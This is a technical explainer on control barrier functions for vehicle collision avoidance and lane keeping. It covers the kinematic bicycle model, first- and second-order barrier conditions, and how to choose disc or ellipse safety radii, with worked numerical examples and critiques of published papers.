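# Control barrier functions for collision avoidance and lane keeping in autonomous driving

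## The car, the road and the barrier function

A control barrier function is a mathematical method for keeping a machine out of dangerous states while something else, such as a human driver or a planning program, decides where the machine should go. It uses a number, calculated from the machine's current state, that stays at or above zero as long as the machine is safe. It then limits the controls so that this number can't turn negative. Control engineers developed the method in its present form in the 2010s with cars in mind. One of the first problems they tried it on was adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down for traffic.

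A car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in a 3.5 m lane, 60 m behind a vehicle doing 20 m/s. The car is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, with a wheelbase (the distance between the axles) of 2.8 m. In the middle of the lane, it has 0.85 m to spare on each side. If it points one degree to the left of the road, it moves sideways at 0.44 m/s and will touch the left-hand line in about two seconds, while closing on the vehicle ahead at 5 m/s.

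The car's commands come from a person, a planner or a learned policy, which engineers call the nominal controller. At every time step, a safety filter between this controller and the brakes, motor and steering checks the command against the limit from the barrier function. A command within the limit goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest command that meets the limit, usually by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) call this a minimally invasive correction in their survey *Control Barrier Functions*. In the example, the correction might be a slight turn of the wheel to the right and some braking.

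### Four equations for a car on a road

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with its future controls, determines how it will move. Four numbers are enough for the car, and three of them are measured relative to the road. Engineers draw a reference line along the road, here the middle of the lane, and drop a perpendicular from the car to it. The position s is the distance along the line to the foot of the perpendicular. The lateral offset d is the car's distance from the line, measured along the perpendicular and counted as positive when the car is to the left. The angle ψ is the difference between the car's heading and the direction of the road, also positive to the left. The fourth number is the speed v. These road coordinates, also called curvilinear or Frenet coordinates, are useful because a lane edge that may be a complicated curve on a map becomes a fixed value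 of d.

The controls are the quantities that a driver or computer can set directly: the acceleration a, negative for braking, and the steering angle δ of the front wheels. With a dot for "rate of change in time", L for the wheelbase and κ for the curvature of the road, the motion is

ṡ = v cos ψ / (1 − κd)

ḋ = v sin ψ

ψ̇ = (v/L) tan δ − κṡ

v̇ = a

This is the kinematic bicycle model. It is called a bicycle model because it merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and kinematic because it uses geometry and leaves out forces. It tracks the position of the middle of the rear axle.

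In the equation for ṡ, v cos ψ is the part of the speed that points along the road, and the divisor, 1 − κd, corrects for bends. The curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the bend, positive where the road turns left and zero where it is straight. On a left-hand bend of 20 m radius, a car 0.85 m to the left of the line drives on a circle of 19.15 m radius, so the foot of the perpendicular moves 20 m for every 19.15 m the car travels. The ratio 19.15/20 equals 1 − κd. The formula fails at the centre of the bend, where every point of the line is equally close to the car and s has no definite value. Sabaa and Emam (2026) use the same coordinates to steer a simulated electric car in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, and therefore require 1 − κd to stay positive. In their worst case, 4.9 m off the line on a bend of about 9 m radius, κd reaches 0.54. A car inside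 its own lane on an ordinary road stays much further from the limit of 1.

The equation for ḋ gives the sideways drift of the example: 25 m/s times the sine of one degree.

The relative heading ψ changes at the car's turning rate minus the road's. Lines through the two axles, each at right angles to its wheel, meet at the centre of the car's turning circle, so the circle's radius at the rear axle is R = L/tan δ. At speed v the car turns at the rate v/R = (v/L) tan δ. The road's heading changes at the rate κṡ as the car moves along it. To follow a left-hand bend of 200 m radius, the example car needs tan δ = 2.8/200 = 0.014, a steering angle of 0.8 degrees.

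Barrier methods need the model to be control-affine, which means that it has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the controls. The functions f and g can be nonlinear in x. The bicycle model doesn't have this form when the steering angle δ is a control, because δ appears inside a tangent. Using u₁ = tan δ as the control instead makes the model exactly control-affine, and the angle can be recovered afterwards as δ = arctan(u₁). *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (2025) does this explicitly. A linear limit on the barrier's rate of change then becomes a linear limit on braking and steering, which a quadratic program can handle. Since the tangent increases steadily over the range of possible steering angles, a limit on the angle becomes a limit on its tangent. *VertexCBF* (2026), which trains neural networks to serve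 as barrier functions, uses the same wheelbase of 2.8 m and restricts tan δ to ±0.3, which corresponds to about 17 degrees and a tightest turning radius of 9.3 m. At freeway steering angles of a degree or so, δ and tan δ are practically equal.

The substitution works this neatly only when the reference point is the rear axle. In a turn, the car's centre of mass moves at a slight angle β to its long axis. A model that uses the centre of mass as its reference point therefore contains the sine and cosine of ψ + β, as in the road-coordinate equations of *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2026). Since β depends on the steering angle, those equations are not linear in tan δ either. *Beyond Collision Cones* (2025) instead uses β as the control and assumes that it is small enough to replace sin β with β. The resulting model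 is control-affine but approximate.

The bicycle model is limited by its assumption that the tyres roll without slipping sideways. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), which races one-tenth-scale cars in simulation, accepts that assumption for low to moderate speeds. Sabaa and Emam aim to keep the lateral acceleration, v² tan δ/L, under 2.5 m/s² so that the assumption holds. For the example car at 25 m/s, this limits the steering angle to about 0.6 degrees and the bend radius to 250 m or more, which allows for a freeway curve but not a hard swerve. Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger (2025), in *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision*, use a fuller model that adds sideways velocity and turning rate to the state and calculates the force on each axle from the slip of its tyres.

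The same paper describes a weakness of every model in road coordinates. Curvature appears in the equations of motion, so when cameras misjudge the shape of the road, the model of the car is wrong too. According to the paper, this is harmless on well-marked highways but serious on narrow roads, where the error in the estimate can be as large as the room to spare. A short calculation suggests that even highways need some care. If the filter takes a bend of 2,000 m radius for a straight road and steers accordingly, the example car drifts 0.6 m off its line in two seconds, and it has only 0.85 m to spare.

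### The safe set and the first-order condition

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state, and the safe set consists of all states with h ≥ 0. The designer decides which states count as safe by choosing h. If h is chosen badly, the guarantee is still rigorous, but it applies to the wrong set of states.

A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. In this framework, proving a car safe means proving that its safe set is forward invariant. In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that, for a system without controls, the set is forward invariant exactly when the rate of change ḣ is not negative wherever h equals zero. This assumes that the gradient of h does not vanish at those points. Checking the points where h equals zero is enough because they form the set's boundary, and a system can only leave the set through its boundary.

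A filter that acted on Nagumo's criterion alone would do nothing until the car was at the boundary and would then have to intervene at full strength. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, warn that controllers of this kind are discontinuous and may chatter, that is, switch rapidly back and forth. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in the safe set errs in the opposite direction, because a car 200 m behind another could then never close up at all. The condition that has become standard lies between these extremes:

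ḣ ≥ −k h

Here k is a positive constant called the gain, with the unit "per second". Far from the boundary, h is large and the condition allows it to fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall decreases as h shrinks, and at h = 0 the condition is the same as Nagumo's.

The proof that h stays non-negative takes two lines. Multiply h by the growing exponential e^(kt) and differentiate:

d/dt (e^(kt) h) = e^(kt) (ḣ + k h) ≥ 0

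so e^(kt) h(t) never drops below its starting value h(0), and therefore h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−kt) ≥ 0.

With k = 1 per second, for example, h is still at least 37 per cent of its initial value after one second. If h(0) is negative, the inequality forces h back up towards zero. Ames and colleagues stress in their 2019 survey that this matters in practice, because sensor noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set, and a controller that keeps to the condition brings it back.

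The condition may use any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 in place of kh. Requiring this wider condition loses very little generality. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues proves a converse: if a closed and bounded safe set is forward invariant, then some such function exists for which the condition holds throughout the set. The converse can fail for unbounded sets, and the paper gives a counterexample in two variables.

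### A barrier for following another car

The best-known automotive barrier comes from a driving-school rule, "half the speedometer", by which the distance to the car ahead in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. In metres and seconds that makes 1.8 seconds' worth of travel. Write D for the distance to the car ahead, v_L for that car's speed and τ for the required time gap. On a straight road with the car pointing along it,

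h = D − τv

ḣ = v_L − v − τa

The acceleration a appears after a single differentiation, because h contains the speed and acceleration is the rate of change of speed. Setting ḣ ≥ −k h and solving for a gives a ceiling on the pedal:

a ≤ (v_L − v + k h) / τ

At 25 m/s the rule requires a gap of 45 m. The example car has 60 m, so h = 15 m. The gain determines how much freedom this margin leaves the nominal controller. The values below are for a car at 25 m/s behind one at 20 m/s.

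| Distance to the car ahead | h | Highest permitted a, k = 0.2 per second | Highest permitted a, k = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 35 m | +1.1 m/s² | +16.7 m/s² (no limit in practice) |
| 60 m | 15 m | −1.1 m/s² | +5.6 m/s² |
| 50 m | 5 m | −2.2 m/s² | 0 |
| 45 m | 0 | −2.8 m/s² | −2.8 m/s² |

If the driver holds the speed, a filter with the low gain starts to brake at 70 m and one with the high gain at 50 m. Both keep h non-negative, and the proof holds for any positive gain. The gain determines how early and how gently the filter intervenes.

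The proof assumes, however, that the car can always produce the acceleration the condition requires. A barrier function is called a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, at least one allowed control satisfies the condition. If the vehicle ahead is standing still and the example car is 45 m away at 25 m/s, h is exactly zero and the state counts as safe, but the condition requires braking at 13.9 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide even on a dry road. The time-gap function is therefore a control barrier function if braking is unlimited, but with real braking limits it is not one over the whole of its safe set.

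### How many derivatives it takes

A designer might prefer a simpler rule, such as keeping the distance at 5 m or more. The barrier is then h = D − 5, and its rate of change is ḣ = v_L − v, which does not contain the control. With k = 1 per second and the example speeds, the first-order condition holds when D is above 10 m and fails below that, whatever the driver or a filter does with the pedals at that instant. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, work through the same case with a car following another that moves at constant speed.

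Differentiating once more gives ḧ = a_L − a, where a_L is the acceleration of the car ahead and a is the control. A barrier's relative degree is the number of times we must differentiate it in time before the controls appear. The time-gap barrier has relative degree one and the fixed-distance barrier has relative degree two.

The lane edge behaves like the fixed distance. For the left-hand line take h = 0.85 − d. Then ḣ = −v sin ψ, again without a control, and a second differentiation gives

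ḧ = −a sin ψ − v cos ψ [(v/L) tan δ − κṡ]

Both controls appear in ḧ, but steering affects it far more than braking does, so lane keeping relies mainly on steering. At 25 m/s and a heading of one degree, increasing tan δ by 0.01, about half a degree of steering, changes ḧ by 2.2 m/s². Braking at 1 m/s² changes it by less than 0.02 m/s².

In the bicycle model the controls change heading and speed, which in turn change position, so a barrier that depends only on position always needs at least two derivatives. The exact number depends on the choice of controls and reference point. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) uses the steering rate rather than the steering angle as a control, and takes the centre of gravity as its reference point. Its distance barrier needs two derivatives, because the steering angle immediately affects the direction in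 which the centre of gravity moves. With the rear axle as the reference point, the steering rate would appear only in the third derivative.

When the control input does not appear in ḣ, engineers can build the speed into the barrier, as the time gap does. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025) refines this idea for a simulated car that has to pass a circular obstacle in its lane. Its barrier equals the plain distance constraint as long as the car's velocity is safe and differs from it when the car approaches the obstacle. The nominal lane-keeping command stays unchanged except near the obstacle. Engineers can also keep the position barrier and apply the first-order condition twice, first to h with a gain k1 and then to ḣ + k1 h with a gain k2, which produces a higher-order barrier condition.

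### Origins of the method

Nagumo's criterion reappeared several times, including in work by Bony and Brezis around 1970. In the 2000s it returned in the form of barrier certificates, which researchers introduced to verify hybrid systems. These systems mix continuous motion with discrete switches, as a car with a gearbox does. A barrier certificate is a function that is at most zero at every possible starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. Finding one proves that the system cannot get from a permitted start to an unsafe state, and there is no need to compute every state it might reach. The word "barrier" comes from optimisation, where a barrier term in the objective function keeps a solution away from forbidden regions.

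Certificates check a system that already has a controller. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, explain the step from checking to design through a parallel with stability theory. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity whose steady fall proves that a system settles at its target. Eduardo Sontag turned it into a design tool by requiring only that some control can make the quantity fall. The earliest control barrier functions did the same for certificates but still required that ḣ never be negative, so a following car could never close up on the car ahead.

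In 2014 Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada relaxed that demand in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* and put the barrier into a quadratic program. This approach came from research on walking robots, where Ames and others had used quadratic programs to meet several control objectives at once. In their cruise controller, keeping the distance was a hard constraint, while reaching the desired speed was a soft one that the program could violate at a penalty. Their barrier was of the reciprocal kind, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. The simplest example is B = 1/h with the condition Ḃ ≤ γ/B for a positive constant γ. Substituting 1/h for B gives ḣ ≥ −γh³, which is similar to the condition ḣ ≥ −k h but with h cubed.

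"Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems" (Ames, Xu, Grizzle and Tabuada, 2016) added the zeroing barrier function h, which goes to zero at the edge of the safe set, to the earlier reciprocal kind, such as 1/h, which grows without bound there. It also worked out how the two kinds relate and extended the earlier examples to lead cars of varying speed and to lane keeping. The zeroing kind has since become the usual choice, because unbounded values are hard to handle on an embedded computer and 1/h is of no use once a disturbance has pushed the car out of the safe set.

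This left the barriers whose first derivative does not contain the control. In 2016 Nguyen and Sreenath published a general method for these, the exponential control barrier function, which treats h and its derivatives as a linear system and sets the gains with the standard tools of linear control. Xiao and Belta's high-order barriers of 2019 allow other increasing functions, such as squares, in place of the constant gains, and with constant gains they reduce to Nguyen and Sreenath's version. The later journal article, *High Order Control Barrier Functions*, presents them as simpler and more general. The extra freedom is also a practical burden, because the results of Xiao and Belta's cruise control simulations depended heavily on which functions they chose.

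## Choosing a safety radius that rules out contact

The barriers for following another car measure distance along the road only. A car that overtakes, merges or swerves needs a barrier that also takes account of the lateral offset, and the usual starting point is the distance between the two cars. Let Δs and Δd be the differences between their road coordinates. The pair barrier is

h = Δs² + Δd² − r²

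where r is the safety radius, the centre-to-centre distance below which the barrier forbids the two cars to go. Squaring the distances keeps h smooth and makes no difference to which states count as safe.

A filter can keep this h from turning negative, but h contains only two points and a radius, while cars are roughly rectangles. A non-negative h therefore rules out contact only if r is so large that two rectangles with centres r apart cannot overlap. Changing the gain cannot make up for an r that is too small. It makes sense to choose r before dealing with the dynamics. *SC3BF* (2026) takes the radius as given and uses a car-like model with limits on speed, acceleration and steering. It proves that a designer can tune its barrier for any positive r so that, at every state of the safe set where the cars are more than r apart, some permitted command satisfies the barrier condition.

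For now the road is straight, so that s and d are ordinary distances, and both refer to the middle of the car.

### One disc around each car

The corners of a rectangle are its furthest points from the centre, at half the diagonal. For the example car this distance is √(2.25² + 0.9²) = 2.42 m. If two cars touch, they share at least one point P. Each centre is at most its own car's half-diagonal from P, so by the triangle inequality the centres are no further apart than the sum of the half-diagonals. Cars whose centres are further apart than that cannot touch, whichever way they point. For two example cars the sum is 4.85 m.

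The radius cannot be smaller, even if both cars always point along the road. When two parallel cars touch with the front left corner of one against the rear right corner of the other, their centres are 4.5 m apart lengthwise and 1.8 m apart sideways, so the distance between centres is again √(4.5² + 1.8²) = 4.85 m. Two corners can just touch at h = 0, so a designer adds a few centimetres to the radius.

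The disc is only slightly too large in the direction of travel, where it requires a 0.35 m gap between the bumpers, but it is far too large sideways. Two cars side by side in the middle of adjacent 3.5 m lanes are 1.7 m apart, yet h = 3.5² − 4.85² = −11.3 m², so the barrier classifies them as colliding. A car in the next lane would have to stay at least 3.4 m ahead or behind, measured between centres, so a filter that enforced this barrier would never let one car overtake another in the next lane.

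The equations of motion track the middle of the rear axle rather than the car's centre. If the example car's body extends equally far beyond both axles, its centre lies 1.4 m ahead of that point. When two cars have the same heading, the distance between their rear axles equals the distance between their centres. If the headings differ by an angle Δψ, the two distances can differ by up to 2.8 sin(Δψ/2) metres, which is 0.24 m at ten degrees. Adding this to r lets the designer keep s and d as they are. A rule that holds for all headings needs a much larger radius. Naderi, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Automated Vehicles on Large Lane-free Roundabouts*, steer simulated cars round the Place Charles de Gaulle in Paris. They measure position at the rear axle and set the distance that guarantees safety at √(4σ² + w²), where σ is the length of the car and w its width. For the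 example car that is 9.2 m.

### Several discs, or an ellipse

Several smaller discs fit a long rectangle better than one large disc. Cut the car crosswise into N equal slices and draw a disc through the four corners of each slice. With car length l and width w, each disc has the radius

√((l/2N)² + w²/4)

and neighbouring centres are l/N apart. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, give this as the smallest radius that covers the rectangle when the discs sit evenly along its long axis. With N = 1 it is the half-diagonal. Two discs per example car have a radius of 1.44 m each, so the cars cannot touch while every disc centre of one is at least 2.88 m from every disc centre of the other. Three discs per car reduce the required distance to 2.34 m. Both figures are below 3.5 m, and cars can pass each other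 again.

Each pair of discs needs its own inequality, so two cars need four inequalities with two discs each and nine with three. A smaller drawback is that the discs extend past the bumpers, by 0.17 m with one disc per car, 0.32 m with two and 0.42 m with three. Two cars with three discs each must therefore keep 0.84 m between bumpers, more than twice the gap with one. The extra gap hardly matters at 25 m/s but does in a traffic jam.

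*Parallel Optimization with Hard Safety Constraints for Cooperative Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers each car with two discs and moves the road edges inwards by one disc radius. If the example car treated its lane lines this way, its room on each side would fall from 0.85 m to 0.31 m. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* uses three discs per car in its road-edge barriers, which would leave the example car 0.58 m on each side.

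Placing discs along another car's axis requires knowing its heading, which a sensor may not measure well. *Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations* (2024) avoids the problem by covering its own car with several discs and the other vehicle with a single one. With three discs on the example car and one on its neighbour, the required distance is 1.17 + 2.42 = 3.59 m, so driving side by side in 3.5 m lanes still counts as a collision. A fourth disc on the example car reduces the distance to 3.48 m.

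An elliptical safety region needs only one inequality. Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou (2021), in *Two-Dimensional Cruise Control of Autonomous Vehicles on Lane-Free Roads*, replace the ordinary distance between cars with √(Δx² + pΔy²), where x runs along the road, y runs across it, and p is at least 1. Points at the same "distance" L from a car then form an ellipse √p times as long as it is wide. Karafyllis, Theodosis and colleagues (2024), in *From Road Congestion to Vehicle-Control Enabled Artificial Traffic Fluids*, favour this measure because it uses the road's width better. In the 2021 paper's example, with cars 5 m long that turn at most 0.25 radians (14 degrees) from the road's direction, the best values are p = 5.11 and L = 5.59 m. The centres of cars side by side then need to be only 2.47 m apart, so a road wide enough for four ordinary lanes could fit 5.8 cars abreast.

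That value of L comes from a calculation that treats cars as line segments with no width, so it misses some overlaps at the corners. Two parallel cars, each 5 m long and 1.8 m wide, overlap by 0.5 m in length and 0.3 m in width when they are offset by 4.5 m lengthwise and 1.5 m sideways. Their elliptical distance is √(4.5² + 5.11 × 1.5²) = 5.63 m, which exceeds 5.59 m, so the formula counts them as safe. The paper's proof that the elliptical distance never falls to L still holds, but it does not rule out a collision between cars of normal width.

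An ellipse that covers the corners of the two example cars when they are parallel has semi-axes of √2 × 4.5 = 6.36 m and √2 × 1.8 = 2.55 m. The point of corner contact lies exactly on this ellipse, so any difference in heading moves it outside, and the ellipse no longer rules out contact. Reiter, Nurkanović and colleagues (2022), in *Frenet-Cartesian Model Representations for Automotive Obstacle Avoidance within Nonlinear MPC*, allow for any heading of their own car by covering it with a disc. They put an ellipse with semi-axes l/√2 and w/√2 around the other car and lengthen both semi-axes by the disc's radius. For the example cars, this gives 5.61 m and 3.70 m, which is again too wide for 3.5 m lanes.

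Even this larger ellipse is slightly too small at the corners, because lengthening both axes by some amount moves parts of its edge outwards by less than that. If one example car stands at right angles to the other, with its centre 3.09 m away both lengthwise and sideways, the two overlap by 6 cm at one corner even though the constraint holds. Adding a small margin to the ellipse prevents this overlap.

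| Shape used for two example cars | Sideways distance between centres | Gap between bumpers | Inequalities per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual contact, parallel cars | 1.80 m | 0 | – |
| One disc each | 4.85 m | 0.35 m | 1 |
| Two discs each | 2.88 m | 0.63 m | 4 |
| Three discs each | 2.34 m | 0.84 m | 9 |
| Ellipse, parallel cars only | 2.55 m | 1.86 m | 1 |
| Ellipse round one car, disc round the other | 3.70 m | 1.11 m | 1 |

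All of these shapes include some empty road, so h can be negative without a crash. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) note this about their safety ellipse in *Barrier-Enhanced Parallel Homotopic Trajectory Optimization for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving*. When another driver cuts in and enters the ellipse, their planner uses the remaining room to bring the car back to the safe set. Designers can avoid the empty space by computing the exact distance between rectangles, but this makes the barrier more complicated.

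### Distance on a bend

On a curved road Δs² + Δd² is no longer the square of the true distance. Consider a left-hand bend of constant curvature κ. The reference line is a circle of radius 1/κ, and a car with lateral offset d is on a circle with the same centre and the radius ρ = 1/κ − d. Seen from that centre, two cars that are Δs apart along the reference line are separated by the angle κΔs. The law of cosines gives the true distance D:

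D² = ρ₁² + ρ₂² − 2ρ₁ρ₂ cos(κΔs) = Δd² + 4ρ₁ρ₂ sin²(κΔs/2)

The second form uses 1 − cos x = 2 sin²(x/2) and the fact that ρ₁ and ρ₂ differ by exactly Δd. The distance that Naderi and colleagues use on their roundabout reduces to this formula when p = 1.

For small angles, the last term is approximately (1 − κd₁)(1 − κd₂)Δs². The factor 1 − κd also appears in the equation for ṡ. It is below 1 on the inside of a bend, so the distance computed from road coordinates is larger than the true distance there.

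Suppose that two cars are on a bend of 50 m radius, both 3.5 m inside the reference line, and that their s values differ by 5.0 m. They are on a circle of 46.5 m radius, so the true distance between them is 2 × 46.5 × sin(0.05) = 4.65 m. With r = 4.85 m the pair barrier is positive, although the cars are closer than the one-disc rule allows. Guaranteeing a true distance of 4.85 m requires raising r to about 5.2 m. On the outside of the bend the error is harmless, since cars 3.5 m outside the line with the same difference in s are 5.35 m apart.

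The general remedy is to divide the required true distance by the minimum of 1 − κd on the straight line between the two cars. Each small step along that line has a true length of at least this minimum times its length in road coordinates, so the same bound holds for the whole distance, even if the curvature varies. In the example, this gives 4.85/0.93 ≈ 5.2 m. On a freeway bend with a 1,000 m radius, the correction is under 2 cm.

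Reiter and colleagues avoid the correction by using two coordinate systems. Their planner keeps the equations of motion and the road edges in road coordinates, but converts each car's position to map coordinates and applies the collision constraint there. This conversion has an explicit formula, whereas the reverse requires a search for the nearest point on the reference line. They also point out that road coordinates distort a car's outline by an amount that depends on the car's position. In their overtaking simulations, the mixed formulation performed better than the usual method of enlarging the outlines, and some versions needed less computing time. A barrier function can use the same conversion, because on a smooth road the map position is a smooth function of s and d.

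### Position errors and the time between updates

If a sensor locates the other car to within a distance e, adding e to r restores the guarantee. If the error is instead bounded separately in each coordinate, r must grow by slightly more than that bound, because errors of 0.3 m in both coordinates put the measured position 0.42 m from the true one. *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) requires the whole barrier condition to hold for the worst error within the bound. This also covers the effect of the errors on the rate of change of h, which a larger radius alone does not. The method assumes that the car knows its own state exactly.

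The method needs a bound on the sensor error, which a statistical noise model may not provide. A normal distribution allows errors of any size, so no finite radius rules out contact. Tolksdorf and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the probability of a collision when the other vehicle's position and heading are both uncertain. A planner can then limit that probability or include it in its cost function.

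The time between updates also matters, because a digital controller holds each command until it computes the next. Naderi and colleagues' proof that cars avoid collisions applies to continuous time, but their simulation holds the controls constant over each sampling period, and they check separately whether the rectangles overlap. Zheng and colleagues require h at each time step to exceed a set fraction of its value at the previous step, which guarantees that h is positive at every step. The fraction shrinks for steps further ahead in the plan. Between steps, the distance can still fall by up to the closing speed times the interval. With 20 updates a second, that is 0.25 m at a closing speed of 5 m/s, and 2.5 m at the same update rate for two oncoming cars travelling at 25 m/s each.

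On a straight road, the allowances for heading (0.24 m), position error (0.42 m) and updates (0.25 m) raise the example car's one-disc radius from 4.85 m to about 5.8 m.

### A radius that grows with speed

A fixed radius also ignores how long a car takes to stop. Many designs therefore let r increase with the car's own speed, for instance r(v) = 4.85 m + τv with a time τ of one second. The barrier and its rate of change are then

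h = Δs² + Δd² − r(v)²

ḣ = 2Δs Δṡ + 2Δd Δḋ − 2 r(v) r′(v) a

where r′ is the derivative of r with respect to speed. The last term brings the acceleration into the first derivative, as the time gap did for car following. Steering does not appear and, as with the lane edge, has to wait for the second derivative. A filter that applies the first-order condition to this barrier can therefore brake but cannot swerve. Differentiating again brings in the steering angle, but also the rate of change of a. Matters are different if the designer centres the disc ahead of the rear axle, because such a point swings sideways as soon as the car turns, and the steering angle then appears in ḣ at once.

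A circle that grows with speed also grows sideways, and at 25 m/s the example's 30 m radius covers every lane of the road. Zhang and colleagues use an ellipse whose two axes are both proportional to speed. They apply it only to the car directly ahead, to cars in a lane that their own car is moving into, and to cars merging into its lane. The first derivative of their barrier likewise contains the acceleration but not the steering angle. At low speed the ellipse becomes too small. If its half-length is the distance travelled in 1.8 seconds, it falls below 4.5 m at speeds under 2.5 m/s, and the example car could then touch the one in front while h is still positive. Adding a constant to each axis prevents this.

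Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, whose simulated cars learn to drive with barrier conditions built into their controllers, provide a published example of the circular form. Their appendix uses the four equations of motion from the previous section and a radius r(v) that increases with speed. Its definitions do not agree with one another. One requires the squared distance to be at least r(v), another sets h to the distance minus r(v), and the barrier condition compares the squared distance with r(v)². A value of 25 would thus mean 5 m in the first case and 25 m in the other two. With k h in place of their general increasing function, the printed condition reads

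2Δs Δṡ + 2Δd Δḋ + k (Δs² + Δd² − r(v)²) ≥ 0

The printed inequality omits the term −2 r(v) r′(v) a, the only one that would contain a control input, so braking and steering have no effect on whether it holds at a given moment. Take the example car at 25 m/s with its centre 32 m behind that of a car doing 20 m/s, τ = 1 s and k = 1 per second. The left-hand side is −320 + 133 = −187, so the condition fails whatever the car does. With the missing term included, braking at 3.2 m/s² satisfies it. The error is probably only in the write-up, since the simulated cars mostly avoided one another.

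Two other features of the constraints affect whether h ≥ 0 rules out contact. The appendix describes √(Δs² + Δd²) as the Euclidean distance, which is wrong on the inside of a bend, and the test environments include a roundabout. Training also adjusts the size of the circles, and the appendix sets no lower limit on it other than zero, so the printed constraints don't keep the radius above the sum of the two half-diagonals.

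## From a second-order condition to a linear limit on braking and steering

With a fixed safety radius, the pair barrier h = Δs² + Δd² − r² has relative degree two, as the fixed-distance barrier does in car following, so the filter needs the higher-order condition.

### The condition and its proof

Define three functions from the barrier and two positive gains:

h0 = h

h1 = ḣ0 + k1 h0

h2 = ḣ1 + k2 h1

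The value of h1 is the margin by which the car meets the first-order condition. The filter enforces h2 ≥ 0, and inserting the definitions turns this into

ḧ + (k1 + k2) ḣ + k1 k2 h ≥ 0

The proof applies the exponential argument for the first-order condition twice. Since h2 ≥ 0 means ḣ1 ≥ −k2 h1, the product e^(k2 t) h1 never decreases, so h1 stays non-negative if it starts non-negative. Then h1 ≥ 0 means ḣ ≥ −k1 h, so by the same argument h stays non-negative if it also starts non-negative.

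Both h0 and h1 must therefore be non-negative at the start, which means that the other car is outside the safety radius and that the car is not closing on it too fast for the distance between them. The condition keeps the car in the set of states that meet both requirements, which is smaller than the safe set.

Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, show what happens when only the first requirement holds. In their simulation, an object moves at 25 m/s towards a wall, and the barrier is its distance from a line 2 m in front of the wall. The gains are 4.5 and 0.5 per second, and the filter can command any acceleration. From 7 m in front of the line, h1 = −25 + 4.5 × 7 = 6.5, and the object stays behind the line. From 2 m, h is positive but h1 = −16, and the object hits the wall. The filter could brake harder, but it starts by decelerating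 at about 120 m/s² because the condition requires no more, and that is too little to prevent the collision.

With equal gains k, the barrier satisfies h(t) ≥ e^(−kt) (h(0) + h1(0) t). If h1(0) is negative, this lower bound reaches zero after h(0)/|h1(0)| seconds, and the condition no longer rules out a violation from then on.

The second requirement, h1(0) ≥ 0, is the same as k1 ≥ −ḣ(0)/h(0), so a designer can often satisfy it by raising the gain. Xiao and Belta note that this works whenever h(0) is positive, but not when the system starts on the boundary and is moving outwards. The two gains enter the combined inequality symmetrically, so only the larger one needs to meet this bound. However, a larger gain means later and harder braking, which real brakes may not deliver.

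Moon and colleagues instead scale the barrier so that it equals −1 at the wall, and replace k1 k2 h in the condition with k1 k2 h/(h + 1), which grows without limit as h approaches −1. They prove that an object starting between the line and the wall never reaches the wall, whatever its speed. In their simulations, the object stops in time from starting points where the ordinary condition failed. However, the proof assumes unlimited braking, and in the hardest case their formula requires about 10⁸ m/s² (the paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, evidently by mistake).

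### Exponential and high-order versions

The exponential barrier of Nguyen and Sreenath leads to the same inequality. As described in Ames and colleagues' 2019 survey, the designer requires ḧ ≥ −K1 h − K2 ḣ and chooses K1 and K2 to place the roots of λ² + K2 λ + K1. Setting K1 = k1 k2 and K2 = k1 + k2 gives the roots −k1 and −k2.

The roots must be real and negative, whereas stability requires only that their real parts be negative. With K1 = K2 = 1, for example, the system is stable but its roots are complex. If h starts at 1 with ḣ = 0 and the condition holds with equality, h crosses zero after 2.4 seconds. Real roots require K2² ≥ 4 K1, which writing the condition with two positive gains k1 and k2 guarantees.

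Xiao and Belta's high-order version also allows squares in place of the products k1 h0 and k2 h1. For the barrier h = D − 5 and a coefficient of 1, a quadratic first function limits the closing speed to h², while a linear one limits it to h. At 20 m the quadratic limit is 225 m/s, which is too high to constrain a car, and at 5.5 m it is 0.25 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. The filter therefore intervenes later and more abruptly. The first function must be differentiable because h2 contains its derivative.

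*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* gets by with a single function to tune. Its condition for a barrier of relative degree two is

Δt ḣ + ½ Δt² ḧ + α(h) ≥ γ Δt³

where Δt is the time between updates. The first two terms are a Taylor estimate of how much h will change before the next update, so the condition lets h lose at most α(h) in one step. The term on the right is a margin for the part of the Taylor series that the estimate leaves out. If α(h) = 0.1 h and the filter updates 20 times a second, the left-hand side matches the two-gain condition with gains of 2.1 and 38 per second. One parameter is easier to tune than two, but one of the equivalent gains is then always large.

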